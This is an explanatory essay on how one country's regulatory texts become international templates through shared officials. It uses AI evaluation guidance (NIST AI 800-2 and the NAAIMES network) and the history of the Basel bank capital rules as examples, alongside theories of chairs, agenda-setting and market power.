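# How one country's AI rules spread through international bodies via shared officials

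## The officials, the bodies and the rules they write

International rules on banks, mobile phones and AI systems often begin with one national agency, which writes a guideline for its own country. A committee with members from many countries later takes up the subject and writes a text for all of them. Quite often the same officials are involved in both. Someone who drafts rules at home may also sit on the international committee, chair it, or work on its staff for a few years. Scholars of international relations call regulators who cooperate directly, without a treaty and largely without their foreign ministries, a transgovernmental network. They disagree about how much the shared officials matter. One country's text may become the international one because its officials held the right posts, because that country has the largest market, or because nobody else had a text ready.

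A recent example comes from AI testing. On 30 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline on automated benchmark evaluations. In these tests, software puts a set list of questions to an AI model and grades the answers to assess what the model can do or how it behaves. The guideline is voluntary. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March.

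CAISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February the network published a list of points of agreement among its members. The American account of that list, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), describes the consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. In July the network finished its first guidance document. The introduction to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) describes the guidance as building on existing documentation, "most notably including NIST AI 800-2", and links to the initial public draft. NIST AI 800-2 was the template, meaning a national rule, guideline or draft that an international body uses as the starting text for its own.

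It is harder to establish who brought the American approach into the network. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, some weeks before it released the draft, so American officials had ample opportunity to press their approach. But the draft was also public, detailed and free, and the network drew on testing guidance from Singapore too. American membership and a citation of the draft suggest that officials spread the approach, but they do not prove it.

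The sequence may soon repeat. In November 2026 the US agency released another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. NAAIMES left uplift studies out of its July guidance but listed them among subjects it might take up later, when it could draw on the American text.

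The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 instructed federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "AI safety institute" remains the handy general term for a government body that tests advanced models or sets out how to test them, though several such bodies, including the British one, have dropped "safety" from their names.

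### Who does what to a text

The chair of a committee runs its meetings, orders its agenda and declares when it has reached agreement. That declaration matters a good deal because many committees avoid voting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share their rules of procedure, define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, so somebody has to judge whether an objection is sustained. A chair can also settle whose draft the members discuss first, or leave an awkward item until the last afternoon. ISO and IEC require their chairs to set national positions aside, and researchers try to measure how far chairs do so.

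The secretariat is the staff who prepare a body's papers, keep its records and draft its texts. One member country often supplies it. ISO, for instance, assigns the secretariat of each committee to one of its national members, and the American National Standards Institute took on the secretariat of the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI when ISO and IEC set it up in 2017. A secretariat has most of its influence between meetings, when its staff turn a loose discussion into the numbered paragraphs that members argue about at the next meeting.

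An editor, whom some bodies call a rapporteur, drafts a single standard. Delegations send in comments, and the editor proposes which to accept and how to word the changes. The working group can overrule the editor, but it is unlikely to reopen every small choice of wording. There are fewer editors than participants. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from its information technology laboratory, lists fifteen AI standards projects to which NIST contributes and marks NIST as editor of one, a data format for reporting AI incidents.

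A secondment is a posting in which a national official works for an international body while still employed by their agency at home. Most of the staff of the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, are seconded officials. They bring their home agency's habits and draft rules, and know whom to call there. After three years in Basel, an official may also go home and advocate for the committee's view.

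A shared official is anyone who holds a national post and an international one, at the same time or one after the other. Peter Cooke, a Bank of England official who chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, is a clear example. Shared officials can write a national rule with the international one in mind, offer it as a template, and later apply the resulting international rule at home. They also know in advance what their own government will refuse. Their power varies widely, and those who don't chair a body, draft its rules or work in its secretariat may do little more than speak for a delegation. Not every editor of a standard is a shared official, since a company engineer can edit one without ever having worked for a government.

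### Six bodies

Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions sit on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose best-known texts set the minimum capital that banks must hold. The committee decides by consensus, and its standards have no legal force until members write them into their own rules.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has about forty members, nearly all of them governments. These governments send officials from finance ministries, justice ministries and similar agencies to write recommendations on combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The FATF works by consensus and its recommendations are not a treaty, but it inspects countries and publishes the names of those that fall short.

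Almost every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that also admits companies and universities to its technical work. Its member governments usually decide by consensus but can vote if they fail to agree. The Radio Regulations they adopt are a binding treaty, but the ITU's technical recommendations are not binding.

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of seven standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America, writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. Company engineers fill most of the seats. Delegates seek consensus, and if they can't reach it they can hold a vote, which needs 71 per cent in favour to pass. The specifications are voluntary industry texts, which the seven organisations publish as their own standards.

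ISO and IEC are private associations with one member body per country, and their joint subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI. Small groups of experts write each draft, the national bodies vote on it, and nobody has to use the result.

NAAIMES, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members publish non-binding advice on what they can agree on. The UK is Network Coordinator, a role that DSIT, the British technology ministry, announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

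These differences affect how well a count of shared officials measures national influence. The members of the Basel Committee, the FATF and NAAIMES are public authorities, so nearly every participant is a national official and the overlap is close to total, though who chairs and who drafts varies. In 3GPP the typical delegate works for a manufacturer or a network operator, and a count of government officials would miss most of the national influence. Pairs of regulators also work together outside any committee. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested a Chinese model's hacking ability and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

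### How a voluntary text gains force at home

ISO defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". NIST uses that definition to distinguish standards from the voluntary guidelines that agencies write on their own, which would make NIST AI 800-2 a guideline. Neither standards nor guidelines are binding by themselves, but both can become binding later.

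National law is the most direct way to give an international standard force. The European Union put the Basel capital standards into a regulation that applies to every bank in its member states, and US banking agencies issue their own versions as federal rules. Legislators can also leave a standard voluntary and reward its use. The EU's AI Act does this with "harmonised" standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, if a company follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may prove compliance in some other way, at its own expense and risk. European standards organisations can adopt ISO and IEC texts as European ones, so a sentence that an editor settles in SC 42 may end up having legal effect in Europe.

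A government can apply a standard to its suppliers without legislation by writing it into purchasing contracts. In the notice for its January draft, NIST said it hoped that good evaluation practice would inform decisions about AI procurement. It has since announced an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI. The notice does not make the draft's practices a condition of sale, but a guideline that purchasing officers use every day can become hard for suppliers to ignore.

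Peer review works through reputation and money. The FATF sends assessors from other countries to examine a government's laws and how it enforces them, publishes the findings, and places weak performers on lists that banks elsewhere consult when deciding how cautiously to treat a customer. The Basel Committee grades its members' rules against its own standards. NAAIMES has no comparable process, but its own members have so far received its guidance well. Australia's industry department posted the guidance, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), on a government website within weeks. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), cites both the American draft and the network's guidance.

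Trade law gives governments a more general reason to follow international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government must base its technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows the international standard and pursues one of the legitimate goals that the agreement names, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. The WTO's Appellate Body enforced Article 2.4 in 2002, when it ruled for Peru against a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, because an international food standard allowed the name for other species too.

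The agreement covers products, and it is unsettled whether it reaches an AI model offered as an online service. The rule also depends on who wrote the standard. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, and that a group which new countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. ISO and IEC should pass that test, but a network of ten members probably would not.

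The US agency NIST also has a route into ISO and IEC, which it calls a "zero draft". It writes a text with public comment, then hands it to INCITS/AI, the committee led by private companies that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI may then propose the text as a new international project. From then on, NIST expects to have no special influence over the resulting standard. It thus gives up formal control to gain legal weight, though the procedure doesn't stop NIST employees from taking part in the project or editing it.

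### Four safety philosophies

When the text of a rule spreads, the safety philosophy behind it spreads too. A safety philosophy is a view of which harms count, how much proof the authorities need before they act, and who must show that a product is safe. There are four competing safety philosophies in AI rule-making, and each is set out fairly plainly in an official text.

The American text is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also bars reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing.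 The American approach focuses on threats to national security. The agency's current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the agency's duties include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Testing is voluntary for developers. Other countries cannot yet use the framework as a template, because the White House finished it in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. They can copy NIST's published guidelines.

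Britain also emphasises testing, but its approach starts from severe and unexpected harm. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI and directed it to focus on the most advanced systems. The paper also said that the institute was not a regulator. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This brought the British list of harms closer to the American one, which may partly explain why the two institutes work together easily.

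The European Union's central text is the AI Act of 2024, whose first article names health, safety and fundamental rights as the things to protect. The Act bans some uses. For "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, it requires the provider to carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before the product goes on the market. The company therefore has to show that its product complies, although for many of these systems it does the checking itself. Guidance from NAAIMES mentions hiring software too, as a passing example of a business choice between missing strong candidates and letting unqualified ones through. An EU lawyer would have started with the effect on applicants. European material appears elsewhere in that guidance, including a footnote on the tests that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires.

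China's text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities issued in 2023. Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security. Security here includes the stability of the state. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion. They also have duties on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property similar to those in Europe. A company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also encourage Chinese organisations to help write international rules on generative AI. China is not a member of NAAIMES, so a Chinese template would have to spread through bodies where China has a seat, above all the ITU and SC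 42.

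## Theory: how a chair, a secretariat or a shared official can shape a rule

Keohane and Nye (1974) pointed out in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* that ministries and agencies form transgovernmental ties with their counterparts abroad, often without close guidance from a cabinet or chief executive. Political scientists had long treated each state as a single actor with one foreign policy. These ties form more easily when officials know each other personally, or when a government is divided, because an agency that is losing an argument at home may find an ally abroad. An international organisation gives such allies a place to meet and can affect how they define the problem.

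Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, went much further, arguing that these contacts could provide a good deal of global government without a world state. Slaughter (1997) wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the state was "unbundling" into courts, regulators, executives and legislatures, each with its own ties abroad. In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) described how officials in such a network influence each other. Regulators cannot give orders to their foreign counterparts, so they have to rely on information, persuasion and habits formed by working together. But an official who is persuaded by a foreign idea can then use legal powers at home to advance it.

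Slaughter took the idea of "regulatory export", in which stronger states pass their rules and institutions to weaker ones, from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who had studied networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, signed cooperation agreements with its foreign counterparts. If a counterpart lacked the legal power to copy features of the American system, the SEC generally asked it to obtain new legislation. The SEC also trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered foreign officials more than twenty courses, which also promoted American pollution-control technology. American antitrust officials spent months or years on postings abroad, in countries from Poland to New Zealand. Foreign governments asked for much of this help. Many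 were building a regulatory system from nothing and wanted a model that worked and looked legitimate.

This is good evidence that the American agencies tried to export their rules, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. Slaughter concedes that she is generalising from clusters of examples, and that it is unclear how far the agencies became the model for everyone else. Raustiala argued that this depends on how concentrated regulatory power is. The SEC had no real rival, but American antitrust officials competed with the European Commission, whose approach won in Eastern Europe. None of these exports needed a committee, since a rule can spread through a training course without a chair or an international text.

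Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, doubted that regulators have as much freedom as Slaughter supposed. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a summary of his argument on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he argued that regulators answer to legislators and interest groups at home, so they can't just pursue the best policy for the world. They also usually can't trade a concession in their own field for one in another, as a foreign ministry might. When members of a network disagree about who should bear the costs, they tend to weaken the standard or accept the one that powerful states prefer, and some regulators later depart from it under pressure from their own industries. Verdier found that networks did well where interests already converged, for instance in pursuing securities fraud among developed markets. If he is right, a shared official still mostly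 represents their own country, but from a position with more influence over the rule.

Slaughter discussed a different worry, that officials who spend years together come to treat political trade-offs as neutral technical questions. In that case, the shared official has drifted from the home country's priorities, and people there may not notice.

### What a chair controls

The most developed theory of the chair comes from Jonas Tallberg, a Swedish political scientist. In *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (2002), he observed that game theorists had mostly left chairs out of their models, in which players differ in what they want and what they know but none presides over the bargaining.

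*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why governments, which guard their authority closely, accept a chair at all. First, a large meeting can't manage its own agenda. If members disagree along several dimensions at once, every proposal can lose to some other proposal, and the discussion may never settle. Second, negotiators hide what they would accept, because revealing it invites others to push them there, so they can miss a deal that all of them would have preferred to none. Third, governments need somebody to speak for the group to outsiders. To deal with the first two problems, they let the chair order the agenda, tell the chair in confidence where their limits lie, and let the chair write a single negotiating text to replace their competing drafts.

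A chair who has consulted all the delegations knows more about the possible deals than any one of them. The secretariat adds to this advantage because its staff know the subject and the rules of procedure, and they traditionally work most closely with the chair. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who also study chairs as political actors, cite the legitimacy and support that come with the office as further advantages. The chair also controls the meeting. According to the United Nations' *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, a committee can do nothing formal unless the chair or vice-chair presides, and no delegate may speak without the chair's permission. Tallberg describes this control as a say over "who gets to say what, when, how and to what effect".

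A chair can use all this to find an agreement that everyone prefers to failure. There are usually several such agreements, and Tallberg expects the chair to steer towards the one closest to the chair's own preference. In his theory, when any member may table a proposal, a chair who is also a national official can have their own delegation table one, while an international civil servant in the same chair would first have to persuade some government to do it. A shared official's home delegation can therefore submit a national guideline, and the official, as chair, can make it the template for discussion.

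Tallberg was less worried about chairs who work for an international organisation, because they mainly want more cooperation and their effects on particular countries should even out over many subjects. This reasoning is harder to apply to a body such as ISO, where a national member supplies each committee's secretariat.

A chair's influence also depends on how members fill the post. If the post rotates, members tolerate some favouritism because their own turn will come. If they elect a chair for a long term, they have reason to pick someone from a country with moderate or weak views, or to appoint co-chairs who watch each other. These precautions make it harder to measure the chair's power, because members may have chosen someone they expected to do little.

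Tallberg's *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* concludes that presidencies of the EU's Council, which for decades passed from one member state to the next every six months, moved outcomes their way. Many EU specialists had doubted that chairs had much power, arguing that presidencies inherit their agenda, are overtaken by events and are expected to be neutral. Jean-Louis Dewost, once head of the Council's legal service, called the presidency a "responsabilité sans pouvoir", a responsibility without power. Tallberg studied six negotiations from 1999 to 2002, including one on recycling cars, and asked whether each would have ended the same way with a different country presiding. He chose governments with unusual preferences because a chair's influence can't be seen when a moderate country presides and a moderate text results. The evidence is fairly good for its kind, but it rests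 on his judgement of what would have happened otherwise. A six-month presidency of a political body is also quite different from a technical committee whose chair may serve for a decade.

Tallberg also sets out a rival account, in which most chairs may try to be neutral because they believe a chair should be. Research on trust partly supports this. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, studied global climate negotiations and found that delegates let a chair go beyond procedure and mediate on substance only when they think the chair is competent and acts in good faith for everyone. A chair who openly promotes their own country's text may therefore lose the chance to write the compromise. Long-serving technical officials, whom their colleagues already trust, probably have more room to mediate than a newcomer with the same title.

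### A worked example on a scale from 0 to 10

The formal model of agenda-setting comes from research on American school budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve and who alone decides which figure they vote on. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level that the law has already fixed. The voters must therefore choose between the proposal and that level, even if they would prefer another figure.

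Suppose five countries are writing a rule on product testing, with strictness measured from 0 (no duties) to 10. The members want 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the one that wants 9 is the chair. If they don't agree, an old rule at 2 applies. Each member prefers whichever text is closer to its own number, and accepts the chair's text in a tie.

The median member wants 5, which is three points above the old rule, so it will accept a text as high as 8, three points above 5. In general, if a member wants *x* and the no-agreement outcome is a lower number *q*, the highest text it will accept is 2*x* − *q*.

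| What the member wants | Accepts at most, if the no-agreement outcome is 2 | Accepts at most, if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 (median) | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 (top of the scale) | 10 |
| 9 (chair) | 10 | 10 |

Suppose five members, including the chair, vote by majority on a text that the chair proposes and nobody may amend. The chair needs three votes and can count on two, its own and that of the member who wants 7. The third has to come from the median member, who accepts at most 8. The chair proposes 8 and wins by three votes to two. If it had proposed 9, the median member would have preferred the old rule.

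If members may offer amendments, the result is 5. Somebody moves 5 against the chair's 8, and the members who want 3, 4 and 5 all prefer it. No other number can then beat 5, because the median member and the two below it vote for 5 against anything stricter, and the median member and the two above it vote for 5 against anything weaker. The chair therefore gained three points only because amendments were banned.

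Under consensus, every member has to accept the proposal. The member who wants 3 is one point from the old rule and will accept a proposal up to one point past 3, so the chair gets 4, which is less than the median member wanted. A rule like 3GPP's, which requires 71 per cent, falls between these extremes. In a committee of five that means four votes, so the chair can do without the member who wants 3 but needs the one who wants 4. That member is two points from the old rule and will accept a proposal up to two points past 4, so the chair gets 6.

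Consensus also makes the identity of the chair much less important. Chairs who wanted 5, 7 or 9 would all end up at 4. Only a chair who wanted less than 4 would produce a different text, and even that chair would have no reason to go below 3, since every member prefers 3 to anything weaker. The result therefore lies between 3 and 4, whereas under majority rule without amendments it could lie anywhere from 3 to 8, depending on the chair. Tallberg argues more generally that unanimity leaves the chair fewer possible agreements to choose from.

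The chair can get a stricter text when the outcome without agreement is worse. If the old rule lapses and the fallback drops to 0, the member who wants 3 will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. The chair then gets 6, which is stricter than the median member wanted, even though every member has a veto. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern in their model, where a worse fallback lets the proposer get more. They concluded, oddly, that most voters may do better if an official can levy some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten to leave them with no school at all.

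A powerful country can also raise the fallback. Suppose it announces that it will apply its own rule, at 6, to every foreign firm that wants access to its market. The member who wants 3 now faces 6 if talks fail, so it gains nothing by refusing a text at 6, and the chair needs no skill to get that text accepted. Something similar happened in banking. The joint American and British plan of 1987, the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the US federal banking supervisory authorities*, changed what other countries would face without an agreement. Oatley and Nabors (1998) conclude in *Redistributive Cooperation* that countries agreed only after American market power had removed the status quo as an option.

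In a consensus body, the most reluctant member and the no-agreement outcome usually matter more than the chair's wishes. But the chair has one large power, which is to declare that consensus exists. If the chair of an ISO committee judges that the member who wants 3 has complained but not sustained its objection, the member who wants 4 sets the limit instead, and the text can go to 6. In this example, that ruling helps the chair as much as the collapse of the old rule would.

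The example assumes that the chair knows everyone's limits. A chair who guesses 8.5 in the majority vote gets nothing, which is why the confidential conversations matter so much. The example also gives all members the same fallback, but in practice a country with detailed rules of its own loses little if talks fail, while a country with no rules may welcome almost any text. Finally, it allows only one proposal, whereas real committees meet again.

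Repeated meetings can strengthen a chair under majority voting, even though members can refuse a proposal and wait for a better one. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can propose again after each vote, adjusting each proposal to whatever text has passed so far. The setter gets exactly the outcome they want from any starting point, even though voters foresee the later proposals. The result depends on a condition called manipulability, roughly that there is always some further change that both the setter and a majority would like. Rules with many separate provisions meet this condition, because the setter can please one majority on one clause and a different majority on the next. It fails on the single scale used here, because no majority will move the text once it stands at 5. The method also doesn't work in consensus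 bodies, where one member can stop any step. But where members vote on a long text with many separate choices, the result is a reason to take the agenda-setter's influence seriously.

### Explanations that don't need the officials

A country may hold the chair and see its text adopted without the chair being the cause. Market size is the most obvious alternative explanation. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) starts from a dominant financial centre, in practice the United States, which writes a rule for its own reasons and won't reverse it to suit others. The outcome then depends on whether other regulators gain by copying the rule and whether the dominant centre suffers if they don't.

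When other countries gain by copying the dominant country's rule and divergence would harm that country, market incentives largely spread the rule, and an international body mainly supplies information and technical help. In other cases, countries gain by diverging. Simmons gives the example of a drug that American regulators have not approved. If Mexican officials think it is safe, the American refusal gives them more reason to sell it. If that sort of divergence harms the dominant country, that country will apply pressure, often through an international body that monitors and punishes. If other countries gain by copying but the dominant country has little at stake, the rule spreads by itself, and an international text adds little more than a "multilateral veneer". If other countries don't gain by copying and divergence does no harm, Simmons expects no common rule.

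On this view, committees do most of their work after the important decision has been made. Simmons calls the negotiations that follow "merely splitting hairs". According to her figures, an American or a Briton had chaired the Basel Committee for nineteen of its twenty-seven years by 2001, and nobody from Germany, France, Switzerland or Japan had ever done so. The countries with the largest financial centres also held the chair for most of that time, so it is hard to separate the influence of a country's market from that of its officials. Simmons also notes that one or two countries dominate finance more thoroughly than most other fields, so her argument may be weaker elsewhere.

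Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), extended the argument to regulation in general. He defines great powers as governments with large internal markets, above all the United States and the European Union. If they agree, a global standard follows and international bodies help put it into effect. If they disagree, each recruits followers for its own standard and picks whichever forum suits it. A large market is probably not enough, though, because an agency also needs expert staff and legal authority to make foreign firms obey its rules as a condition of market access.

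Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), studied private standards bodies such as ISO and IEC, where market size explains less than one might think. They argue that the advantage there goes to countries whose experts hear about a project early and arrive with one agreed position. European countries tend to have a single national standards body at the top of an orderly system. The American system is split among many competing organisations, so American firms often learn of international work late or speak with several voices. Arriving early with a full draft gives a country a lead, because latecomers have to argue against an existing text and may have to pay to change their products. A country that arrives late can therefore lose even if it holds the chair.

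There are two simpler explanations. First, countries may copy a rule because it is available and looks respectable. Tallberg describes a school of sociologists and political scientists who think that governments adopt institutions mostly because others regard them as proper, whether or not they work well. An official with a close deadline may also copy a rule just to save time. Second, one country's agency may know more than the others. Simmons notes that what the world calls "best practices" in financial supervision usually comes from the United States and Britain. The people who know most are also likely to get the chair, so expertise could explain both why a country holds the post and why the rule follows its approach.

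### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about events that historians and statisticians can observe.

| Explanation | The chair changes | A small country holds the chair | The home government reverses its policy | Line-by-line comparison of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chair, secretariat or editor steers the text | The text moves towards the new chair's preferences, mostly where members vote | The text moves its way during its term | The official follows the new line, and so do later drafts | Matches cluster in the passages that the official or the secretariat drafted |
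| Chairs are neutral and delegates trust them | No shift towards the new chair's country | It does as well as a large one | The chair carries on as before | Wording comes from many delegations |
| Regulators export rules through contacts and training | Little change, because the contacts remain | The strongest agency's model still spreads | Foreign agencies keep what they learned, at least for some years | Similar concepts and structure, even in countries outside the committee |
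| Large markets decide | No change | No effect on the main obligations | The common rule follows the new policy, or splits into rival ones | The main obligations match; the wording could come from anyone |
| Early movers with one national position win | No change | It can win if it has the first full draft | The old text survives, because change is now costly | Close match to the earliest complete draft |
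| Others imitate | No change | No effect | The copies survive | Long copied passages, including terms that make sense only at home |
| The best experts win | No change, unless the experts leave too | It can win if it has the best experts | The text stays until the evidence changes | Borrowings from several countries, with technical reasons for departures |

We would expect the text to move when a new chair arrives only in the case in the top row, so a clear shift towards the new chair's home rule would be strong evidence that officials matter. The absence of a shift would be much weaker evidence that they don't. In the worked example, consensus produced a 4 under three quite different chairs.

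Large countries often have both the chair and a large market, so the best way to separate the influence of the two is to study small countries that held the chair. But members may elect a small country because it has no strong views, so a historian needs a case where the small country wanted something unusual. Tallberg looked for this kind of case in the EU.

A policy reversal at home can help distinguish an official's influence from the country's. Suppose a new government abandons a rule while its official is still drafting the international version. If the draft changes within months, the official was probably following instructions, or the other members were following the market. If the draft survives, the other members may have grown attached to it, or the official may have come to believe in it. Drafts and minutes sometimes show which explanation is right, but the published text rarely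 does.

Copied wording doesn't identify the person who brought the template, especially when the template was public, as NIST AI 800-2 was. Passages that match a draft the home agency had not yet published are much stronger evidence, because only someone with access to that draft could have supplied them. A close match also doesn't rule out market power. Simmons set out to explain how rules spread and expressly left their content aside, so other countries may accept a rule because of the size of one country's market, while an editor from that country may have shaped the wording of a particular clause.

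## Archives: bank capital and money-laundering rules

Bank capital rules are good for testing these explanations because two countries' joint draft and the final international text are both published, and historians have worked through the Basel Committee's minutes. A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money and the profits it has kept. Losses use up this capital before they reach depositors, so supervisors want banks to hold plenty of it, but bankers tend to find it expensive.

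Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, used an example to show why bank supervisors watch each other. Two banks each have $100 of assets, but one has $5 of capital and the other has $2.50. If the shareholders of both expect a return of 50 per cent, the first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. A supervisor who requires more capital makes the country's banks safer but puts them at a disadvantage, unless supervisors abroad require the same.

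### The Bank of England's ratio

Until 1979 the Bank of England supervised British banks informally, without a legal mandate. In 1973 and 1974 falling property prices brought a group of barely supervised lenders close to bankruptcy, and the Bank and the large clearing banks had to organise rescues. The Bank then formed a working group with the clearing banks to discuss how to judge whether banks had enough capital. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) covers the discussions from that point on.

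The group's 1975 paper described a "risk assets ratio". To calculate it, a supervisor multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness, adds up the results and divides the bank's capital by the total. The Bank's second paper, *The Measurement of Capital* (1980), set the weights. Balances at the Bank of England had a weight of zero, loans a weight of one, and property that a bank owned a weight of two, probably because the property crash was still recent. The Bank refused to set a fixed minimum ratio and continued to discuss each bank's ratio with that bank in confidence.

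During the talks on the 1980 paper, Peter Cooke was both the Bank's head of banking supervision and chair of the Basel Committee. When the bankers worried that supervision was becoming too rigid, Cooke answered that other countries, which were then trying to harmonise capital rules in Europe, would not accept a system of "excessive vagueness". He was using the prospect of an international rule to get a stricter national one. His predecessor as chair, George Blunden, had already approved of this tactic, saying that it was "perfectly legitimate" for members to use the committee's decisions to strengthen their position with their own banks (minutes of December 1975, quoted in Drach (2018), *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*).

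But the British did not invent risk weighting. When the Basel Committee compared its members' rules at the start of 1975, it found that continental European countries tended to weight assets by risk, while the "Anglo-Saxon" countries had no formal ratio (Goodhart 2011, *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*). Switzerland had applied one capital requirement to mortgages and government securities and another to everything else since the 1930s. After 1977 an advisory committee of the European Economic Community drew up its own risk ratio for observation only, with weights of 0, 20 and 100 per cent.

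Drach counts at least seven members of the Basel Committee who also sat, at some time, on the Groupe de Contact, an informal group of European supervisors, and at least eight, including Cooke, who sat on the European advisory committee. Amrein concludes that much of what the Basel Committee knew about capital came from national and European work. By the 1980s a risk-weighted ratio was therefore a likely choice for any international rule, whoever chaired the committee. The chair and the drafters could still affect the weights, the definition of capital and the minimum.

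### How two countries went around the committee

The demand for an international minimum for bank capital came from Washington. When Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, large American banks were close to ruin, and Congress had to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund, which many voters saw as a bailout of those banks. In return, Congress passed a law in 1983 setting a capital standard for American banks. Congress also told the Federal Reserve to seek an international agreement, because foreign competitors did not have to meet that standard.

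In March 1984, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker proposed to the central bank governors in Basel a minimum capital requirement of 5 per cent of all assets, without risk weights, and they rejected it. An insider recalled that supervisors greeted the plan "with a yawn", a remark that Blom (2011), in *Banking on the public*, takes from Kapstein's later work. The governors still gave the committee a new mandate to work on convergence. Drach found in the archives that they also brought more supervisors into the secretariat and let Cooke, the committee's chair, make recommendations that some members did not support. This greatly increased the chair's power, since the committee decides by consensus.

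Japan, France and Germany opposed the exercise. The committee's staff calculated the capital of large banks under several definitions, and in March 1986 the committee published a report on off-balance-sheet business, meaning promises, such as guarantees, that can turn into loans. After nearly three years, the committee still had no common standard.

In the last months of 1986 the Bank of England and the American regulators held separate talks in London and Washington. On 8 January 1987 they published the result, the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987). A Bank of England notice issued the same day, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), traced the Bank's existing ratio to its 1980 paper. It described the new system as similar in many respects both to that ratio and to proposals that American regulators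 had published in January 1986. Blom, citing the political scientist Duncan Wood, adds that the British system had itself inspired the American proposals, so the British method probably reached the joint text through both the British and the American sides.

To reach the agreement, the Bank gave up the weights of 150 and 200 per cent that it had applied to property, unquoted investments and loans to connected companies. It had argued against fixed ratios in 1980, but now accepted a published minimum for all banks in both countries. It also kept its old practice of setting an individual ratio for each bank, which would be confidential and higher than the minimum.

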